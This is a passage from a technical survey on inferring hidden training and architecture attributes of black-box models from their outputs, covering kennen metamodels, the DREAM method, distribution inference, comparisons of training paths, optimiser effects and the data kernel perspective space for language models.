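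*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* chooses questions for language models by how strongly they bring out the main difference among the reference models' answers. In all three of its tests, the chosen questions gave lower error than random ones. Choosing questions probably helps more with language models than it would with digits, because the questions vary much more in how relevant they are to the attribute.

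### Architecture families on ImageNet

Oh and colleagues used only kennen-o in their test on 19 photograph classifiers, because designing images for such big networks would have taken too much computation. The networks came from five architecture families, with two to five networks in each. In every trial, they held out one network per family to test on and trained the metamodel on the other 14. Accuracy rose from 90.4% with 100 photographs to 94.8% with 1,000.

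The metamodel could not have achieved this just by estimating a network's accuracy or size. The SqueezeNet family is easy to distinguish by error rate, since its networks misclassify about 42% of photographs and no other network misclassifies more than 31%. But a metamodel that recognised only SqueezeNet and guessed among the other four families would score 40%. Two of those four, VGG and VGG-BatchNorm, have the same numbers of layers, almost the same numbers of parameters and similar error rates.

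Still, 19 networks is a very small sample. The 100 trials reused these networks in different combinations, so they provide less evidence about unfamiliar networks than 100 independent targets would. For SqueezeNet, the metamodel had only one reference network to learn from.

Oh and colleagues then measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target network's family. They used other networks to design almost invisible changes to photographs that would make the target misclassify them. The target misclassified 82.2% of the altered photographs when these networks came from a mix of families, and 85.7% when they came from the family that the metamodel had predicted. Knowing the true family would have raised this only to 86.2%, while full access to the target raised it to 100%. Knowing the family therefore helped the attacker only slightly, and the prediction provided nearly all of that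 benefit.

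## When the target was trained on different data or with different settings

In the main digit experiment, the targets resembled the reference models, but real targets often won't. Oh and colleagues tested mild versions of this mismatch by splitting their collection of models by an attribute instead of at random, which they call *extrapolation splits*. In one split, all the reference models were trained with SGD or Adam and all the targets with RMSprop.

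The metamodel is then bound to get every target's optimiser wrong, so Oh and colleagues leave the attribute they split on out of the score and average over the others. They report a *normalised accuracy*, which compares this average with the one for the same attributes under the random split:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy under the extrapolation split} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy under the random split} - \text{chance}} \times 100\%$$

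A score of 100% means the metamodel does as well as it did on targets that resemble its reference models, where its accuracy was still well below perfect. A score of 0% means it does no better than chance.

Take the RMSprop example. Eleven attributes remain once the optimiser is left out. Kennen-o averaged 73.5% on these under the random split, and chance is 35.0%. Its normalised accuracy was 83.0%, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 67.0%:

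$$\frac{67.0 - 35.0}{73.5 - 35.0} \times 100\% \approx 83\%$$

The unfamiliar optimiser therefore lowered accuracy on the other attributes by about 6.5 points, or 17% of the lead over chance. The table gives the results for all six splits.

| Reference models | Targets | Kennen-o (%) | Kennen-io (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 2 or 3 layers of each kind | 4 layers of each kind | 77.1 | 80.7 |
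| SGD or Adam | RMSprop | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| SGD or Adam, batch size 64 or 128 | RMSprop, batch size 256 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Two quarters of the data | The other two quarters | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Quarters of the data | Halves or the full set | 81.7 | 86.8 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that failing to cover a few attributes is not too damaging. That seems fair for the attributes they score, but the metamodel is certain to mispredict the attribute they leave out, which may be the one an investigator cares about. If the optimiser counted as zero, kennen-o would keep 69% of its lead over chance instead of 83%. With an unfamiliar batch size as well, it would keep 42% instead of 64%.

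Kennen-io, which designs its own images, kept more of its lead than kennen-o in every split. This is surprising because its images look nothing like digits, and one might expect them to rely on quirks of particular reference models. Oh and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

The split between quarters of the data is the most relevant to outsiders, who rarely have the target's training images. Some of the drop in performance on this split may come from the metamodel having fewer examples to learn from, rather than from the difference in images. Only about 3,200 models in the collection were trained on any given pair of quarters, so the metamodel must have had fewer than the usual 5,000 examples.

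The scoring could have the opposite effect, depending on whether Oh and colleagues counted data size. Every network in that test trained on 15,000 images, so a metamodel can hardly get data size wrong. If they counted it, kennen-o kept only about 74% of its lead on the other ten attributes, but they probably didn't. In the last split in the table, the metamodel can never name the right subset, and counting that certain failure would imply that it did better on everything else than it had with no shift.

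In any case, the change of data is small, since all four quarters are parts of MNIST.

### Photographs, cartoons and sketches

In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues tested a much larger change. They used a collection of images that shows the same categories of object in several styles, including photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each style is a *domain*, a source of data with its own character. They trained a metamodel by Oh and colleagues' method, using reference models that had all been trained on cartoons. Its average accuracy was about 80% when the target had also been trained on cartoons, but about 40% when the target had been trained on photographs or sketches.

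An accuracy of 40% is almost the same as chance, which averages 39.8% over the nine attributes. The change of domain therefore removed essentially all of the lead over chance, whereas the change from one quarter of MNIST to another removed about a sixth. Eight of the attributes also appear in the digit experiment: activation function, dropout, max pooling, kernel size, the two layer counts, optimiser and batch size (here 32, 64 or 128). The ninth is *batch normalisation*, which some networks use to keep the signals between layers at a standard average and spread.

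The likely reason is that the training images affect the outputs far more than the optimiser or dropout does. A network trained only on cartoons and one trained only on photographs will give different probabilities for the same picture, even if their developers made the same choices otherwise. A metamodel trained only on cartoon classifiers was never trained to separate the effect of the images from that of the other choices.

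An investigator who knew the target's training data could train a new set of reference models on it. Li and colleagues note that this is extremely slow, since each new target could require another set. They instead assume that the investigator knows only the target's *label set*, the list of categories it can return, which commercial services usually disclose.

### Features that hide the domain

An investigator needs to know only the target's labels to gather substitute data. If the target distinguishes dogs from horses, the investigator can collect photographs, cartoons and sketches of both without knowing which style the target was trained on. Li and colleagues' method, also called DREAM, starts from this substitute data.

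1. Train reference models on each domain separately, with varied attributes in every domain.
2. Build a probe set with equal numbers of images from each domain and send it to every reference model. The main experiments use 100 queries. As in kennen-o, each model's outputs form one long row of probabilities.
3. Pass each row through a *generator*, a neural network that turns it into a shorter list of numbers, or *features*.
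4. Train one *discriminator* per domain. The cartoon discriminator, for example, receives the features of a reference model and estimates the probability that the model learned from cartoons.
5. Train the generator to make the discriminators fail, so that its features no longer reveal the domain.
6. Train a classifier to predict the attributes from the features, and adjust the generator to help it.

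A generator could satisfy the fifth step alone by turning every row into zeros, which would hide the domain but also erase all other information. The sixth step prevents this by rewarding features that still reveal the attributes. In each round, the software first improves the discriminators, then improves the generator and the classifier together.

In slightly simplified notation, the whole objective for $m$ domains is

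$$\min_{G,\Phi}\;\max_{D^1,\dots,D^m}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim i}\big[\log D^i(G(o))\big]+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim j}\big[\log\big(1-D^i(G(o))\big)\big]\Big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\mathcal{L}(\Phi(G(o)),y)\big]$$

Here $o$ is a reference model's row of outputs, and $o\sim i$ means that the model was trained on domain $i$. $G$ is the generator, $D^i$ is the discriminator for domain $i$, and $\Phi$ is the attribute classifier. The terms in large brackets are high when each discriminator gives a high probability to models from its own domain and a low one to the rest. The discriminators are trained to raise these terms and the generator to lower them. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the cross-entropy loss on the true attributes $y$, as in kennen-o.

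To examine a target, the investigator sends it the same probe set, passes the outputs through the generator and reads the classifier's predictions. This requires no further training, so the investigator can use one set of reference models for many targets with the same labels.

The generator learns to remove the differences between the training domains, and the method assumes that this will also remove whatever sets a new domain apart. This can't be checked during training, because the new domain may differ from all the others in some other way. The method also needs each attribute to leave some trace that is common to all domains. If dropout changes the outputs of cartoon classifiers in one way and those of photograph classifiers in another, there may be no common trace for the generator to keep.

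### Which attributes survive

To test this, Li and colleagues withheld one domain at a time, trained on the others and used models from the withheld domain as targets. The December 2024 version of *DREAM* gives the accuracy for each attribute.

When photographs were the unseen domain, DREAM predicted dropout with 59.2% accuracy and a variant of kennen with 50.7%, where chance is 50%. For the optimiser, where chance is 33.3%, DREAM scored 40.5% and the kennen variant 37.9%. DREAM therefore closed about 18% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy for dropout and 11% for the optimiser, while the variant closed 1% and 7%. DREAM is better on both attributes, but neither method would be much use to someone who wanted to know how a particular photograph classifier was trained.

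Li and colleagues also built classifiers of handwritten digits from several sources, including EMNIST, a later collection drawn from the same US archive of handwriting as MNIST. With EMNIST as the unseen domain, DREAM predicted batch normalisation with 91.0% accuracy and dropout with 65.0%. Both are yes/no attributes with a chance level of 50%, so the shares of possible gain are 82% and 30%.

Batch normalisation therefore remains easy to predict when the target was trained on a different digit collection. Dropout is only weakly predictable in that case, and on photographs both dropout and the optimiser are almost impossible to predict. Batch normalisation has an advantage over the other two because it remains part of the finished network and helps compute every answer. Training choices were as easy to predict as architecture in the main digit experiment, but these results suggest that this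 may not hold when the data changes. Two unseen domains and three attributes are limited evidence for a general rule.

The fall from Oh and colleagues' 94.6% for dropout to *DREAM*'s 59.2% is not a reliable measure of the effect of distribution shift. The networks in *DREAM* used a dropout rate of only 10%, which probably changes a network less than a 50% rate would, and would be harder to detect even without a shift. The two papers also used different networks and, for this comparison, different kinds of images. Comparisons within *DREAM* are safer, such as the one between its method and the kennen variant on the same targets.

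Investigators can run the same test on their own reference models. If the models come from four domains, they can train the classifier on three, measure its accuracy for each attribute on the fourth, and repeat this for every domain. If accuracy for an attribute falls to chance whenever a domain is withheld, that attribute is not worth predicting for a target with unknown data. Good accuracy would be less conclusive, since the target's data may differ more from all four domains than the domains differ from one another.

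### References of the wrong kind

Outsiders may also guess wrongly about what kind of model the target is. The best measurements of this come from work on predicting facts about the training data. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) tried to tell whether half, or some other proportion, of a model's training records were about women. They trained reference models on both mixtures and sent the same queries to these models and the target. They then compared pairs of reference models, one from each mixture, and chose the mixture whose model gave probabilities closer to the target's in more of the pairs.

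On models that predict income from US census data, this worked 86.9% of the time (chance is 50%) when the references and the target had similar *capacity*, the ability to learn complicated patterns. Accuracy fell to 72.7% when their capacities differed.

A mismatch lowers accuracy more when the reference models are simpler than the target than when they are more flexible. Suri and colleagues tested two simple kinds of model (linear models and random forests) and two small neural networks. Their individual results average 82% when the reference models and the target are all neural networks, but only 63% when the investigator uses simple models to study a neural network. For simple targets, the average falls from 92% to 82% when the investigator uses neural networks as references. This is one dataset, but it suggests that an investigator who is unsure about the target should err towards reference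 models that are too flexible.

Using a shortcut to train the references can also reduce the investigator's accuracy. For classifiers that detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, accuracy was 85.3% when references and targets had the same architecture and were trained from scratch. It fell to 71.0% when the investigator built the references on top of an existing face recogniser. Suri and colleagues convert such figures into the number of training records one would need to see directly to guess as well, and that number fell from about three to half a record. The loss was much smaller for models that estimate age from X-rays of hands, where accuracy fell from 96.7% to 91.2%.

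A similar problem arises with language models. Developers make most specialised models by *fine-tuning* a general one, called the *base model*, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. An outsider may not know which base model the developer used. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors and tried to estimate the percentage of patients who were women. They fine-tuned reference models on datasets with between 20% and 80% women, had each write many texts from the same three openings, and counted how often certain words appeared. They then trained a metamodel to estimate the percentage from those counts.

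They then used Llama 3 as the base for the references and Llama 1 as the base for the targets. The mismatch made little difference when they fine-tuned the models on the whole conversation, but when they trained the models only to produce the doctor's replies, the typical error rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20.

The error was 20 points both for targets with 30% women in their data and for targets with 70%. Always answering 50% would give the same error, so the mismatch made the estimate useless for these targets.

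Huang and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned on whole conversations learns to imitate them closely, whichever base model it started from. A model fine-tuned only on replies has to invent the patient's part, and may still do so using what the base model learned. The words the metamodel used fit this explanation. For Llama 1 models fine-tuned on whole conversations, the most informative words included "his", "her" and "female", and their frequencies followed the percentage of women almost perfectly. For those fine-tuned on replies, the list included rarer words such as "scanty" and "ovaries", whose frequencies followed the percentage less closely.

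## Why some training choices change outputs more than others

Dropout is easy to predict from a digit classifier's outputs and batch size is hard to predict, even though both act only during training. To find out why, Oh and colleagues took 1,000 target networks, each with its row of 1,000 output probabilities, and used t-SNE to plot each network as a dot on a flat map. t-SNE puts networks with similar rows close together and receives no information about their attributes.

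When the dots representing the networks were coloured by attribute, networks with dropout sat apart from those without it. Networks with tanh activation and networks trained with RMSprop each formed a cluster. Ten runs from different random starts gave much the same picture.

The tanh cluster is easy to understand, because tanh is the only one of the four activation functions that changes positive signals. Oh and colleagues don't explain the dropout cluster. A plausible reason is that dropout pushes every network to spread its evidence over many units, whereas a larger batch only makes the gradients steadier.

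An attribute can be predictable from the outputs even if it forms no clear cluster on a two-dimensional map, because the map shows only a little of what 1,000 numbers contain. Max pooling did not cluster clearly when the queries were ordinary digits, although kennen-o predicted it better than any other attribute. It clustered better when the queries were kennen-io's designed images.

The metamodel tends to confuse neighbouring values, such as two layers and three. This would be expected if each extra layer shifts the outputs a little further in the same direction, so that the outputs of three-layer networks overlap with those of two-layer and four-layer networks. The scores therefore depend partly on how far apart the experimenters set the values. Batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256 are close together, and telling 16 from 4,096 would probably have been much easier.

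Batch size may also be hard to separate from data size. Every digit network made 100 passes through its training images, so the two settings together fixed the number of weight updates. A network trained on all 60,000 images in batches of 256 made about 234 updates per pass, and so did a network trained on 15,000 images in batches of 64. If batch size affects outputs partly by changing the number of updates, that part of its effect won't help tell these two networks apart.

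### Measuring the distance between two networks' predictions

The map shows that some choices produce clusters, but t-SNE distorts large distances, so it can't show how much each choice changes the outputs. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) measured this directly in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The configurations differed in architecture, optimiser, batch size, learning rate, random seed, *weight decay* (which pulls weights towards zero) and *data augmentation* (which randomly crops and flips the training images). They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 *checkpoints*.

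They treated each checkpoint as a point in a space of predictions. With 50,000 training images and ten probabilities per image, nine of which are free to vary, this space has 450,000 dimensions. Like kennen-o's row of outputs, a checkpoint's position describes a model by its outputs, but it uses many more numbers.

To compare two checkpoints, they used the *Bhattacharyya distance*, averaged over the images:

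$$d_B(P,Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $C$ is the number of categories, and $p_n(c)$ and $q_n(c)$ are the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to category $c$ for image $n$.

Take one image and two categories, cat and dog. Network A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and network B gives 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is

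$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.4} \approx 0.735 + 0.200 = 0.935$$

and the distance is −ln 0.935, or about 0.07. Both networks answer "cat", so a comparison of their labels would find no difference at all. A third network that gives cat 0.1 and dog 0.9 is 0.51 away from A. Two networks with identical probabilities have a sum of 1 and a distance of 0.

Networks also learn at different speeds. If one network takes the same route as another but twice as fast, comparing them step by step would make them look different throughout. Mao and colleagues therefore compared networks at equal *progress*. They marked a starting point, "ignorance", where every category has the same probability, and an end point, "truth", where the right category has a probability of 1. A checkpoint's progress $s$ is the position of the nearest point on the shortest route between them, from 0 to 1. The distance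 between two training paths is then the average distance between checkpoints with the same progress:

$$d_{\text{path}}(u,v) = \int_0^1 d_B\big(P_{u(s)},P_{v(s)}\big)\,ds$$

The paths were very similar. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between checkpoints, and 50 captured 98%. On test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. Mao and colleagues suggest that all the networks fit the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses simpler linear models to argue that the task itself keeps the number of dimensions low.

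Paths differed mainly by architecture. Convolutional networks followed one group of paths, while fully connected networks and those based on attention (the mechanism used in most language models) followed others. Optimisation had the second-largest effect, but it was small. The paths of convolutional networks trained with Adam grouped together, but in the other architectures different optimisers led to similar paths. Weight decay, which Mao and colleagues count as regularisation, also made little difference. They used no dropout in these networks, so their finding about regularisation doesn't extend to dropout.

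Network size had surprisingly little effect on the path taken during training. A residual network with 43.9 million parameters followed much the same path as one with 0.3 million, but got further along it in the same number of updates. This fits kennen-o's weak score at predicting the number of parameters.

Comparisons of fully trained networks give a similar ranking of training choices. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared pairs drawn from 82 ImageNet models, mostly of similar accuracy, by counting the photographs that only one model in each pair classified correctly. Pairs that differed only in their random starting weights disagreed least. Disagreement was higher when settings such as dropout and learning rate differed, higher still for differences in architecture, then training objective, and highest for differences in training dataset.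 This helps explain why, in *DREAM*, a change from cartoons to photographs obscured the effects of the other training choices.

This is consistent with the finding that training choices and architecture were equally easy to predict in the digit experiment, because the architectures there differed less. A change of architecture in the digit collection means using three layers instead of two, or a 5 by 5 kernel instead of a 3 by 3 one, while in these two studies it can mean replacing convolution with attention.

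### Small differences can still be predictable

Kennen-o's 71.8% accuracy at predicting the optimiser is harder to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 results. If the choice of optimiser barely changes the path a network takes during training, it might seem to leave little evidence in the outputs for a metamodel to use.

A classifier can use even a small difference in outputs if it is consistent. Suppose that switching optimisers raises one output probability by 0.01 on average, while the random seed makes it vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. A guess based on that probability alone would be right only about 60% of the time. Combining 100 such probabilities would give the right answer more than 99% of the time if they varied independently. Real outputs don't vary independently, so the actual gain is smaller.

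*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives an example of a small, consistent effect. It reports the percentage of pairs of same-digit images that pass a certain geometric test in networks trained on MNIST. For fully connected networks, the standard deviation of this percentage was 0.07 points across five seeds and 1.64 points across SGD, Adam and RMSprop. For convolutional networks, it was 0.11 and 1.22. The paper describes the measure as only mildly sensitive to the optimiser, which is fair given that the averages are above 88%. But the standard deviation across optimisers is 11 to 23 times the standard deviation across seeds. These ratios are rough because the optimiser comparison had only three runs per architecture.

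In the CIFAR-10 measurements, too, even a change that had little influence on the path usually moved the predictions by at least about as much as the seed did. A checkpoint was typically about 0.05 away from the average of networks that differed only in their seed. When Mao and colleagues grouped the configurations by distance, nearly all were still separate at a threshold of 0.05. This comparison is approximate, because two networks are usually further from each other than from their group's average.

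The two experiments also differ in that Kennen-o uses only finished networks, while the distance between paths averages over the whole of training. Much of the structure that three dimensions capture reflects training progress, which gives little information about the optimiser. Comparing networks at equal progress removes, by design, differences in their final progress, but these differences remain in the outputs of finished networks, where a metamodel can use them. For example, networks with weight decay finished with lower progress, and so did one convolutional design when trained with Adam, even though it made no errors on the training images.

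### The shared learning rate

The digit networks shared a learning rate of 0.1, which may also have made the optimiser easier to predict. Mao and colleagues instead used 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam at their smallest batch size.

The same learning rate produces very different step sizes in these optimisers. SGD multiplies the rate by the gradient, which is often small. Adam's first update moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost exactly the learning rate, however small that gradient is. Under a common default initialisation, a unit with 1,000 inputs starts with weights between about −0.03 and 0.03, so a learning rate of 0.1 makes Adam's first step about three times the size of the largest weight. RMSprop's first steps are larger still, because its basic form lacks Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. This could be why RMSprop networks formed a cluster of their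 own.

If so, kennen-o partly learned to recognise networks trained at an unsuitable learning rate, and would do worse on networks whose developers had tuned the rate. This is an inference, and some evidence counts against it. After Oh and colleagues removed the poor classifiers, the remaining networks were still split about equally among the three optimisers (33.8% RMSprop, 32.5% Adam and 33.7% SGD), and were almost equally accurate whichever was used. The rate therefore can't have reduced accuracy much, although it could still have changed the small probabilities that the metamodel relies on.

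Training the same kind of metamodel on a new collection of networks, with the learning rate tuned separately for each optimiser, would test this directly. If accuracy in predicting the optimiser stayed near 72%, the shared learning rate would not explain the original result. If it fell most of the way to 33.3%, the original score would mainly reflect the shared rate. Training 3,000 such networks would take about ten days of processor time.

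If the experimenters tuned the learning rate for each optimiser, Adam networks would usually have lower rates than SGD networks, and the metamodel might detect the rate instead of the optimiser. The experimenters could separate the two effects by training networks at several rates for each optimiser and keeping some of those rates out of the reference models. An auditor may not care about the distinction, because real developers tune their rates too.

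### Evidence that optimisers lead to different functions

Other work, in which each optimiser had its own learning rate, suggests that the optimiser does change what a network learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. They say that the architecture determines which functions a network could represent, and the optimiser helps determine which of these it can learn.

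In one of their examples, small networks learn three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another. They compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, an optimiser that also takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. The networks started from identical weights, and each optimiser had its own tuned settings. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions, and an outsider could see this difference in their answers. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution in themselves, and few developers train digit classifiers in this way.

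*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a mechanism and proves it for a simple case. The data are points on a plane. One class forms one cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary between the classes is bent, but a straight vertical line does nearly as well.

In one study, small networks trained by gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only left-right position, the stronger of two patterns in the data. Networks trained with a simplified Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient component, learned a bent boundary. This method takes equally large steps in both directions, so the networks also learned the weaker up-down pattern. In the study's simulations, full Adam behaved like the simplified version, with a learning rate one thousandth of that used for gradient descent.

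A difference between two networks' weights is weaker evidence than a difference between their outputs, because many settings of the weights can produce the same predictions. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained networks on images of digits with SGD and with a method that uses the curvature of the error. The two kinds of network had very different weights but similar errors on test images. The difference in weights alone doesn't show that someone who sees only the outputs could tell the two kinds apart.

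The most careful measurement of outputs comes from finance. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how much large US companies' share prices would move the next day. They combined four architectures with three optimisers: SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. They tuned the settings for each combination and trained it 13 times with different seeds. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, only seven differed detectably in average error.

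The predictions themselves differed more. Cortesi and colleagues measured the distance between two networks as the root mean square difference between their predictions on 564,795 held-out observations. They then divided the average distance between networks trained with different optimisers by the average distance between repeated runs of the same optimiser:

$$R = \frac{\text{distance across optimisers}}{\text{average distance within each optimiser}}$$

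A ratio of 1 means that changing the optimiser alters the predictions no more than changing the seed does. The table gives the results for Adam and Muon.

| Architecture | Between Adam runs | Between Muon runs | Between Adam and Muon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 2.08 |
| Convolutional | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 | 1.38 |
| LSTM | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 | 1.39 |
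| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 | 1.13 |

The fully connected networks have the highest ratio partly because Muon's runs were unusually consistent. Dividing by the larger of the two within-optimiser distances instead lowers their ratio to 1.35 and the transformer's to 1.08, which is not reliably different from 1. For LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time, Adam and SGD were also no further apart than repeated runs of the same optimiser.

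Cortesi and colleagues then trained networks from identical starting weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as repeating a run. This is strong evidence that the training method causes the difference. But an outsider doesn't know the target's seed, so the lower ratios in the table better reflect the differences a metamodel would have to detect.

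They also tested how the networks responded to a single unusual day, by changing one past value and holding the others at their average. Convolutional networks trained with different optimisers reacted differently to a shock on the most recent day, even though their errors were similar. Share prices are so noisy that many functions fit them about equally well, so the optimiser probably has more influence here than it does on digits.

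### What makes an attribute predictable

An attribute is easy to predict when it changes the outputs by more than everything else does. For a yes/no attribute and a single query $x$, this can be written as

$$\text{separation}(x) = \frac{\big|\text{mean output with the attribute} - \text{mean output without it}\big|}{\text{spread among networks with the same value}}$$

The metamodel combines many such separations, so each can be small if the differences are consistent.

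The spread in outputs includes the effects of all the other settings as well as the seed. Kennen-o had to detect the optimiser while the activation function, the number of layers, the training images and several other attributes also varied. That is harder than the finance comparison, where only the training method and the seed changed within each architecture. How predictable an attribute is therefore depends on how much else varies between the networks. The same dropout setting, for example, will be easier to detect in a collection of nearly identical networks than in a varied one.

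How much a training choice changes the outputs also depends on the queries. Networks that fit their training images almost perfectly must give almost the same answers on them. On CIFAR-10, networks that had learned the training images well gave outputs within 0.02 of the correct answers on those images, but up to 0.58 away on test images. An investigator who wants to learn how a network was trained should therefore avoid querying it with its own training images.

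Some queries reveal one attribute in particular. Vasudeva and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with a coloured patch that was a misleading clue to the right answer. When they reversed the link between patch and answer, networks trained with Adam did better than those trained with SGD, so images with a reversed patch help distinguish the two optimisers.

In the example of points on a plane, the choice of queries can determine whether the optimiser's effect is visible. Suppose the single cloud is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the other two at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The straight and bent boundaries give the same label at all three centres. At (−0.05, 0.3), the straight boundary puts the point in the left class and the bent one puts it in the right class. An investigator who queried only the centres and received only labels would wrongly conclude that the optimiser had left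 no trace.

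## Comparing language models by embedding their answers to the same questions

A metamodel can take an image classifier's numerical outputs directly as input, but a language model returns text, and two models can give the same answer in different words. The *data kernel perspective space* therefore compares the meanings of the answers. It represents each model as a point, with models that give similar answers close together. *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models* (Helm et al., 2024) introduced the method, and *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) used it to predict facts about individual models.

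The method uses an *embedding model*, a neural network that turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a *vector*. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

### From answers to a map

The procedure has six steps.

1. Ask each of $n$ models the same $m$ questions, $r$ times each.
2. Turn every answer into a vector with the embedding model $g$.
3. Average the vectors for each model and question. If $f_i(q_j)_k$ is model $i$'s $k$-th answer to question $j$, the average is
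$$\bar{x}_{ij} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} g\big(f_i(q_j)_k\big)$$
4. Calculate the distance between every pair of models:
$$D_{ii'} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \bar{x}_{ij}-\bar{x}_{i'j}\rVert^2}$$
5. Use *multidimensional scaling* to give each model a position $z_i$ in a space with few dimensions, so that the distances between positions match the distances $D$ as closely as possible:
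$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\;\sum_{i,i'}\big(\lVert z_i-z_{i'}\rVert-D_{ii'}\big)^2$$
6. Train a classifier (or, for a numerical attribute, a regressor) on the positions of the reference models, and apply it to the target's position.

The fifth step is useful because researchers rarely have many reference models. With 100 questions and vectors of 768 numbers, each model's answers produce 76,800 numbers, and a classifier trained on 50 models could easily find accidental patterns in them. This is less likely when the classifier uses each model's position, which has only a few coordinates.

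Suppose there are three models and two questions, and the embedding model gives only two numbers per answer. Model A answers the first question twice, and the vectors are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), which average (0.8, 0.2). The full set of averages is:

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| C | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.5) |

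A and B differ only on the first question, so the distance between them is

$$D_{AB} = \sqrt{\frac{(0.3^2 + 0.3^2) + 0}{2}} = 0.3$$

In the same way, A and C are 0.4 apart and B and C are 0.5 apart. A map with A at (0, 0), B at (0.3, 0) and C at (0, 0.4) reproduces all three distances exactly. With more models, two dimensions are usually too few for an exact fit, so the scaling finds the closest fit.

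Now suppose that, of the three models, only C was trained on medical records. If a fourth model is closest to C, a nearest-neighbour classifier will predict that it was trained on medical records too.

### What must grow for the positions to converge

Language models vary their answers, so a map drawn from a few answers only estimates the "true" map, the one based on each model's exact average answers. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, proved that the estimate converges to the true map in three situations:

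- If the models and questions stay fixed, the number of answers per question must grow.
- If the number of questions grows too, the number of answers per question must grow faster than the average variability of the answers. Real models have a maximum answer length, which limits this variability, so the questions can increase at any rate.
- If the number of models also grows, the same condition is enough.

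The last two results also assume that the distances between models converge as the number of questions increases. All the theorems guarantee recovery of the map only up to rotation, reflection and shift, but these changes do not affect a classifier that uses distances.

The results for growing question sets are weaker than they look. Both 2024 papers on the theory and its applications divide the total difference between two models by $m$, whereas the formula above in effect divides it by $\sqrt{m}$. If the vectors have limited length, the total difference grows no faster than $\sqrt{m}$, so dividing by $m$ shrinks every distance towards zero as questions are added. The theorem then holds only because all the models converge to the same point. In the experiments, dividing by $m$ changes only the scale of the map. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative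 models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2025) divides by $\sqrt{m}$.

They also bound the error for a finite number of answers. The bound goes to zero if the number of models grows more slowly than $\sqrt{mr}$, so with a fixed set of questions, the number of answers per question must grow faster than the square of the number of models. This requirement is stricter than in the earlier theorems because the bound covers every model's position at once. The bound also requires the differences between models to stay large relative to the noise. They show that this happens when the models fall into a fixed number of groups and the models within each group have identical average answers, though most real collections don't divide so neatly.

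Most of the experiments use one answer per question. Random variation in wording then puts even two copies of the same model some distance apart, and asking more questions doesn't remove that distance. This doesn't happen if the models always give the same answer to the same question, as they do in many benchmark tests.

Helm, Acharyya and colleagues prove that as the estimated positions converge, a classifier trained on them becomes as good as one trained on the true positions, but even the true positions may not reflect the attribute an investigator wants to predict. In the example above, A and C gave the same average answer to the first question. An investigator who asked only that question would find both models at the same point, however many answers the investigator collected, and could never learn that one of the models trained on medical records.

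Averaging can also hide an attribute. A model that always gives a balanced verdict on a politician could have the same average vector as one that praises the politician half the time and condemns them the other half. For attributes like this, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues suggest comparing the full distributions of answers.

### Which experiments varied the training

In their largest 2024 experiment, Helm and colleagues made 550 "models" from one copy of Llama 2 7B Chat. The models differed only in the sentence placed before each question, which was about Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics who also promoted eugenics. Helm and colleagues asked 100 questions about Fisher and predicted how often each model would say yes to another question, "Was RA Fisher great?" Their predictions improved with more questions and more models.

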